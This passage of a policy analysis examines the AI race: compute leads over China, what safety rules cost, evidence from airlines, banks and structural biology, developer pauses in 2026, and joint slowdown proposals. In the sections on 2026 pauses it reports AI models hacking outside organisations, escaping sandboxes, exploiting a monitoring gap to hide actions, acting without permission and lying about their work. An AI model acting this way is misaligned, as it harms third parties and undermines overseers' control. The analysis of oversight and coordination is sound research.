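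China has more compute than its purchases and production suggest because it also uses smuggled and rented chips, so counts that leave these out overstate the compute lead over China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total.

Comparing countries exaggerates the advantage of individual companies. The five American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the world's total. China had 2.8 million, more than OpenAI, which used about half of its compute to serve customers. China's compute is spread across many companies and uses, but a national project that gathered most of it could match any single American developer. If all five American developers pooled their compute, they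 would have about 2.2 times as much as China. To have seven times as much, a coalition would also need the chips that cloud companies use for other work.

### What a coalition could change

A coalition of developers could make distillation harder by sharing information about suspicious accounts and restricting access to its best models, although it would lose some customers. It could also keep its methods secret, but it could not stop staff from leaving or followers from learning just by seeing what is possible.

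If American developers moved compute from customers to research, they would widen their lead over China but lose revenue that pays for more chips. They have more revenue to spare than Chinese developers do. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Only governments can do much about smuggling and overseas rental. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that the United States could attach conditions to the chips it exported but had not used this power to restrict remote access. It had few tools for data centres on its own soil, because selling chips to a Chinese company's American subsidiary does not count as exporting them. Carnegie suggests that this gap in the rules may have been deliberate, since renting let the government see what Chinese companies were doing and cut off their access later if it chose.

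By early December the Commerce Department had made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia, and Nvidia had begun tracking where its chips are, Hindustan Times reports. Tencent's president said that its model training would slow. Small developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have less money and fewer stockpiled chips, so they may suffer more. Chinese companies could still find middlemen in other countries, and in the longer run they may get more chips from domestic factories.

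### What safety rules would cost

In November 2025, Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that the cost of safety rules would be 1 to 2 percent of the cost of training a model. That cost would reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8 to 1. The rules then under discussion included publishing safety policies, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether models could help with attacks that cause mass casualties.

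Alexander starts from the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He supposes that OpenAI would pay $25 million for similar work and that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, which makes testing about a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise this to about 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

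His figure for the training cost looks too high. Epoch puts OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, and OpenAI needs much of that for customers and experiments. If training cost $2.5 billion, testing alone would come to 1 percent, and the same tenfold allowance for everything else would bring the total to 10 percent, which would still leave an advantage of 9 to 1. Starting from the measured ratio of 7 instead of 10 also makes little difference, since subtracting 10 percent would leave 6.3 to 1.

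Delays from safety work could matter more than the money spent on it. When compute quadruples every year, stopping research for a month sets back progress as much as losing about 11 percent of compute. Testing that delays a release while research continues would set back progress much less.

The compute ratio overstates how much compute the United States can give up. With compute quadrupling every year, a six-month lead corresponds to a ratio of only 2. The table shows how much lead would remain if every American developer permanently gave up the same share of its compute, starting first from a tenfold advantage with no copying, then from a six-month lead.

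| Compute given up | Lead with a tenfold advantage and no copying | Lead starting from six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 6 months |
| 2% | 19.8 months | 5.8 months |
| 10% | 19 months | 5.1 months |
| 25% | 17.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 13.9 months | None |
| 90% | None | China is ahead |

Alexander's conclusion holds in both columns, because a safety tax of 1 or 2 percent delays the leader by only a few days. A tax of 50 percent would use up the whole lead in only one of them. The last column may be too pessimistic, since a follower that depends on copying would slow down when the leader does. If the frontier moves as fast as the Institute for Progress calculation implies, a six-month lead corresponds to a larger compute advantage, and the United States could give up about 72 percent of its compute before losing the lead.

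Alexander thinks exporting chips to China would damage the American position far more than safety rules would. Using Institute for Progress projections, he reports that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and about twice as much if it also sold China better chips. The drop from 10 times to twice would reduce the advantage as much as an 80 percent safety tax. He adds that some safety rules might lengthen the lead, because better security would make models harder to steal, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

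## Whether organisations with slack spend it on safety

A developer that is far ahead has room to do more safety work but may not choose to. No AI developer's model has held a long lead since GPT-4 in 2023, so there is little direct evidence of what a leader would do. However, economists have measured how profits and competition affect how much care companies take in other industries. In 2026, several AI developers also paused training or held back models even though they were not far ahead.

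### Airline profits and accidents

An airline can save money by postponing maintenance or cutting crew training, and passengers can't easily tell. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines with less money to spare had more accidents. She used data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, counting as an accident any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, because an accident can reduce profits.

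Her model was

expected accidents = departures × exp(b × margin + other factors)

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of flights abroad and the year. A negative b means more profitable airlines have fewer accidents per departure. Rose's main estimate was −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54, which is a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It implies that raising an airline's margin by 7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in her data, would reduce its accidents by about 7 percent. At early 1980s accident rates, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

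The effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that profits and safety are linked only because good managers both make money and prevent accidents. Good management would not easily explain why the same airline had more accidents after financially bad years than after good ones.

Most of the effect seems to come from the smaller airlines in the sample. For them, the same rise in margin was associated with 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish that the groups differed, so Rose also looked at incidents, hazards that end without serious harm. At 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at the small airlines, but slightly more at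 the largest. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, since a careful airline may report more of its own mistakes. To explain the difference, Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely.

According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, however, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal and a small saving could decide whether it succeeded. A developer in a close race may be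 similarly tempted to cut safety spending.

Rose's results give some support to the idea that companies use slack for safety, but she measured financial slack, not a lead over competitors. The airlines she studied also had stronger reasons to be careful than AI developers have. A crash kills an airline's own customers, insurers and employees watch its safety record, and federal inspectors enforce a minimum standard. The average airline in the sample had more than one accident a year, so there was a record to judge it by. If profits made little difference at the largest airlines because they were closely inspected, a government could make AI developers' caution depend less on their slack by inspecting them closely too.

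### Banks with something to lose

Banking shows another way security might make a company more careful. When a government insures deposits, savers have little reason to care what their bank does with their money. A bank that takes a large risk keeps the profit if it succeeds, while the insurer pays much of the loss if it fails. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why deposit insurance worked well in the United States for most of fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. He argued that competition had reduced banks' charter value, the future profits that come with being allowed to run a bank. The owners lose these profits if the bank fails, so a high charter value gives them a reason to be careful.

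Suppose a bank could make risky loans that would earn it an extra 20 if they went well, but had a 10 percent chance of making it fail. If the bank's future profits are worth 100, it expects to gain 18 and lose 10, so it makes the loans. If they are worth 300, its expected loss rises to 30, so it turns the loans down. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer whose lead protects a large future income, if a disaster would end that income.

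Keeley's working paper of the same title (1988) tests this hypothesis using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Many later economists accepted the general idea, and it influenced regulators. But Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the evidence and judged it mixed. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, say part of the problem is that most studies had a good measure of either risk or competition, but not both.

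Boyd and de Nicoló gave a reason to expect less competition to make banks riskier. A bank with few competitors can charge higher interest. Its borrowers then need bigger returns to make a profit, so they choose riskier projects, and more of them fail to repay. The bank can end up in more danger without becoming less careful itself. A dominant AI developer could cause a similar problem if its lead pushed the companies behind it to take larger risks.

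A company can also become more careful but less safe. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which competition reduces banks' profit margins and brings them closer to failure. The banks may respond by making safer loans, but they are still more likely to fail because thinner margins leave them less money to absorb losses. A substantial rise in competition can also reduce a bank's incentive to build up capital for bad years. By analogy, developers in a close AI race might become cautious out of fear but still lack the time and compute for the safety work they want to do.

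The charter-value argument applies to AI if the leader would lose its business in a disaster, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It applies less well if the harm would fall mostly on other people and the developer would stay in business. Banks also don't race to make a discovery, so we can learn little from this research about how much time a leader would spend on safety.

### Rushed research in structural biology

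Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they race to publish because the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, where researchers deposit these structures, to see whether competition made the work worse. The data bank scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

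The economists first estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone started work on it. They used facts known at the time, including the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other researchers would cite its structure. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. Researchers finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

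The difficulty of working on important proteins doesn't seem to fully explain the lower quality of their structures. When Hill and Stein tried to adjust for difficulty, the result barely changed. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with over 80 percent of everyone else's. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these groups' quality should fall just as much on important proteins as other groups' does, but it fell less. In a survey of scientists in several fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who thought the project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

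Of the three industries, this one is most like AI, because its competitors choose between doing research well and doing it first. The structural-genomics groups also show that researchers will use freedom from a race to do better work. However, they had that freedom because their funder gave them a different goal and no investors expected them to win. Their example is therefore better evidence about a publicly funded coalition with a safety mission than about a private company that happens to be ahead. In Hill and Stein's model, teams can't see one another's progress, so no team knows whether it is ahead.

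Structural biologists can also correct a rushed result. Later teams redid many of the poor structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Developers might repair a faulty AI product in the same way, but they could not redo an experiment that ended in a catastrophe.

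### What AI developers spend on safety

If every developer published the share of its compute and staff that went to safety, it would be easy to check whether that share rose when a developer pulled ahead. Anthropic's figure for safety, about 6 percent of its research compute, covers only one week in July 2026. If that week was typical of the first half of the year, and if all the compute that Anthropic did not use for customers counted as research, the company spent about $350 million on computing for safety in those six months, or about 4 percent of its total spending on compute and 2 percent of its revenue. Both assumptions are rough.

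Staff figures are less informative. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that when Anthropic postponed the training of its next model in November, it had already moved dozens of people from teams that train and run models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was raising the number to well over 100. This figure counts the people who moved, not the share of employees who work on safety.

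Anthropic's safety policy also doesn't require it to publish how much compute or how many people it devotes to safety. The company must issue a Risk Report every three to six months describing the dangers of its models and the protections in place, but the required contents don't include those figures. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about Anthropic's safeguards without learning whether it spends more on them when it has a longer lead.

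In 2023, during GPT-4's long lead, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligent AI. The timing is consistent with a leader using its slack for safety. But the pledge doesn't show that OpenAI followed through, and one company in one year isn't enough to establish that the lead was the reason.

### A promise to pause if ahead

Anthropic has made the connection between leads and caution part of its safety rules. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risk acceptable, regardless of what other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this commitment with promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors.

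| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
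| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A highly capable model is one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. For AI research, Anthropic's working test is whether the model could fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In July the company added that a model does not pass this test if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

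None of the three promises covers a close race against a rival with weak safety measures, where Anthropic is free to delay but has not promised to. Yet most of the models of AI races predict the greatest danger in a close race. A narrow lead may not count either, because Anthropic needs clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up, and its rivals may have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If it does pause, its promise lasts only until the lead is gone, so the pause is a version of what Carlsmith calls burning a lead.

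Anthropic's reason for the change is the collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote in February that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason. The old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause.

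Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

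The company has since put more emphasis on its freedom to be cautious. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations that the promises don't cover. Both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve any decision to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models create the danger anyway.

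Anthropic's policy is evidence that at least one developer expects to use a large lead for safety, but not that it would do so. Anthropic made the promise before it had such a lead, and by the time it had one, it would also have more to gain from keeping that lead.

### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Developers have shown restraint in 2026 even though none was far ahead. Earlier in the year, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of offering it to every customer. Such a restriction gives up revenue, but it does not have to slow research or reduce the developer's lead in capability, because the developer can keep using the model itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had released updates to its Mythos line by late November, so the caution was temporary for this family of models.

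OpenAI gave up research time when it paused some of its training after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. It paused again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the September pause lasted 11 days and covered both the internal use of OpenAI's frontier models and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

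OpenAI used the pause in training to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

The longest lead that any model has held since GPT-4's is roughly three months, and eleven days is about 12 percent of that. OpenAI could accept that delay even in a close race, and it had strong reasons to act. It had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These organisations could identify the company that had harmed them, complain in public and perhaps sue. A developer has less reason to pause for a danger that has not yet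 hurt anyone.

OpenAI also decided for itself when its systems were safe enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

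While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model completed difficult tasks better than its predecessors but was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

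OpenAI lost whatever the model would have earned, but it kept its place near the front. By November, its GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on Epoch's index. Customers also have their own reasons to avoid a model that misreports its work and acts without permission, so part of this restraint may be safety that any developer will pay for because buyers can see it.

Meta, which has less compute than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, also delayed its Muse model and cited safety and security concerns. In August it had disclosed that Muse had hacked another company during a security test, after what Meta called a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company that is behind has no lead to protect, so it loses less by delaying than a leader would. It may also blame safety for a delay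 that has other causes, which makes Meta's decision harder to interpret than OpenAI's.

Companies don't always respond to incidents with openness, let alone restraint. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The public mostly learns about restraint from the companies that choose to announce it, so a list of pauses can make the industry look more careful than it is.

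Anthropic made the most expensive of these decisions on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that it would delay the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and postpone the general release of some new models until it had better ways to detect and prevent misuse. He called the training delay a precaution, not a response to a particular incident, although Anthropic had found in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

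Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called it significant given the fierce competition among American developers. It is also nearly a quarter of the six months in which a model earns most of its revenue, though Anthropic can keep selling its existing models while it waits. Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress because smaller research projects are continuing. The company is moving staff to safety work and building separate computing systems to protect its models from theft. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

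Anthropic and OpenAI had the top two models when Anthropic made this decision. Anthropic's February promise to delay applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Its chief executive calls the race fierce, so that condition was probably not met, and the company appears to have been more cautious than it had promised to be. It had plenty of money, having raised $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November, and investors valued it at about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Like a bank with a high charter value, it had a great deal to lose from a disaster, but its new shareholders might object to slower growth.

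The decisions of OpenAI and Anthropic count against the claim that only a developer with a large lead can be cautious. They fit better with Fudenberg and Koh's result that a firm will slow down, whatever its rival does, if it believes the danger is high enough. A series of hacking incidents could well have changed these companies' beliefs about the danger. The decisions are also easier to explain if each company expected the others to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei had both called for a slower pace in September.

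However, these delays were short compared with the 17 months or so of safety research that Gan's scenario requires even if a developer devotes all of its compute to it. OpenAI's 11 days and Anthropic's six weeks total less than two months, and neither company stopped all of its capability research for that long. Developers in a close race have shown that they can make repairs and add security after something goes wrong, but not that they could spend a year working on a problem that has yet to cause visible harm.

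Anthropic's plans for newly trained models give some idea of how much more it would do without competitors. It is trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it to develop the next one, though safety researchers can use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days in the law he wants to bind every frontier developer, Business Today reports. The longer wait would apply only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, but Anthropic would accept a delay at least four times as long as its own if its rivals had to accept it too.

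## How developers in a close race can slow down together

A developer in a close race can stop some of its work for a few weeks, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but one that slowed down for a year on its own would probably lose its place. If all the developers accepted the same limit, each could do more safety work without falling behind the others. The difficulty is getting every developer to accept the limit and keep to it.

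### When only one developer slows down

Gan calculates how much a single cautious developer would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his scenario, three evenly matched developers each spend half of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one of them commits to spending only 0.06 percent, the share that a common rule would set, the other two cut their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. It would fall to 6 percent if all three followed the rule, so one developer acting alone achieves about 27 percent of the rule's reduction in risk.

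| Research share one developer commits to | Research share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three commit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit in the first row comes from the cautious developer's own restraint. If its rivals had carried on at 50 percent, Gan's formulas would give a 61 percent chance of catastrophe, so its restraint alone would provide a fifth of the common rule's benefit.

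Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what one firm can do. In their model, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development should cause its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan also assumes that rivals believe the commitment, so credibility doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

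In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how many developers there are and how large the prize is. When one developer slows down, each of the others becomes more likely to win. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if its chance of winning was small before, extra speed now improves that chance by more, which is a reason to speed up. When the developers are nearly level, a small act of restraint makes the others slow down only if

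Π / B > N(N − 2)

where, as before, Π is the prize, B is each developer's own business and N is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be worth more than three times the business, and with five, more than 15 times. Gan sets it at exactly three times for three developers, so a small step has no effect on the others and only a large one slows them down.

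The models also differ in what developers can do when competitive pressure eases. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, so they can move some into safety. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute, which rules out that shift. If real rivals would respond to lower pressure by doing more safety research, 27 percent is too low. If there are many rivals and the prize is modest, it may be too high.

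Amodei believes that a careful company also influences its rivals through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then become more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place without intensifying the race as much. Recruitment may well spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it seems unlikely to persuade a rival to give up a year of progress.

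A promise by all three developers would work only if someone enforced it. Suppose they agree to the 0.06 percent limit and one secretly returns to 50 percent. That developer finishes in 18 months while the others take 69 and, by Gan's formulas, has a 96 percent chance of winning the prize. The chance of catastrophe rises from 6 to about 40 percent, but the cheating developer's expected payoff still rises by about 40 percent.

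### What the developers have proposed

Amodei set out a plan for slowing down together in September 2026. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains, he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which developers and governments could take in any order:

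1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

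Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also supported Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of the newest models but would do little about a model that escapes from its developer during training or testing, as several did in 2026.

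More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing requires. The Future of Life Institute asked for more in its 2023 open letter, which called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says none did because none could be confident that the others would follow. Tools for checking compliance would address this problem directly.

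On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more detailed proposal. Amodei asked Congress for a law with five elements, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or approved third parties would test models and audit developers.
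- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- The authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposes requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They write that OpenAI's pause in September hurt the company's competitive position and that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind.

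Bueno de Mesquita argues that AI companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, because a common rule would relieve them of pressure from their rivals. Critics are more suspicious of the companies' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argues that established companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow, and that Amodei gives too little thought to controlling the regulator (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

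As of early December, no common limit on speed exists. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models. Amodei's proposal is aimed at a Congress that the Democrats will control from January 2027.

### What a common rule could limit

Besides limiting speed, developers can agree on safety standards for testing, security and monitoring. In June Anthropic proposed binding standards for any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). These companies would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator,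 and a government agency could block dangerous models. An outsider can check whether a company ran a required test or filed a report. But a company can meet every standard and still develop as fast as it can, and a standard may be out of date by the time everyone has agreed on it.

A limit on research compute restricts speed much more directly. An inspector could count a developer's chips but would need internal records to see how the developer was using them. A developer might classify capability research as safety research. It could also find better methods and progress faster with the compute it was allowed.

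Amodei's proposed waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would give people time to study a model before it helped to build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. To enforce it, evaluators would have to see which models a company's researchers and automated agents were using. A developer could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as a large gain in capability.

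Some proposals let a developer go as fast as its safety work allows. The law could require every developer to have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough. A developer could then get ahead by solving safety problems sooner, so competition would favour safety research. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes safety cases before major training runs that use reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. It thinks this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, but that figure is a judgment. Such a rule could fail if the assessors accepted a bad argument or if nobody knew how to make a good one.

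OpenAI's thresholds require a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to be able to monitor its model reliably. OpenAI has published its own perplexity results over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive. Developers would need to use the same test text to compare results. The other tests would matter a great deal, because a model might get better at hacking or research in the later stages of training without getting better at predicting text.

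Embedded evaluators could help enforce the limits set by other measures. Amodei compares them to the officials who work inside some banks. The sooner they discover a breach, the less a developer can gain from it. In Gan's model with three evenly matched developers, a secret head start raises the cheat's chance of winning the prize from 33 percent to 35 percent if it lasts one month, 44 percent if it lasts six months, and 55 percent if it lasts a year. Evaluators can fail if a company restricts what they see or if they keep quiet to avoid losing access. They also need to report to someone with the power to act.

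Developers can also make conditional pledges. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Such a pledge doesn't require a developer to do anything until the others act, so everyone may wait for someone else to go first. Whether developers would keep their pledges depends on what they stand to lose. In the two-developer example at the start of the report, such pledges could hold if each developer would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, but not if each would lose only 50.

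Finally, developers can stop competing with each other. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. People could easily see whether OpenAI was still training competing models. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so it could decline to help without clearly breaking its promise. In a close race, several rivals might also meet the condition at once.

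A developer's promise to assist a rival is as important as its promise to stop competing. On Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, Anthropic would still have had less compute than Google DeepMind if OpenAI had stopped competing without sharing its compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic had pooled their compute, they would have had about 1.9 times as much as DeepMind and could have moved roughly 46 percent of their research compute to safety without falling behind it. Google could have cancelled most of this advantage by giving DeepMind more of its chips.

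### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company promises to

- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
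- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results.

The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards, and the accord states that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law.

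Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the event without signing. The companies have no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so each can choose its own, and none has to publish the results. The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

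Gan argues that the accord will therefore not slow the race. Each developer still gains as much as before by arriving early, and still chooses its own research share. The audits might lead developers to do more safety research, so Gan calculates what would happen if every developer had to devote more of its compute to safety research.

| Safety share of every developer | Research share they choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance under a common rule on research |
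|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

More safety research lowers the risk, but developers respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 percent improvement in productivity would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63 percent if nobody sped up. Because the developers raise their research share to 61 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent.

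Gan probably overstates how much developers would speed up. In the last row they spend 75 percent of their compute on research and 25 percent on safety, leaving nothing for customers, because the model does not count revenue earned along the way. A real developer that kept 45 percent for its customers would have 30 percent left for research. In Gan's scenario it would take about 21 months to finish instead of 18, so a large compulsory safety share could slow developers slightly.

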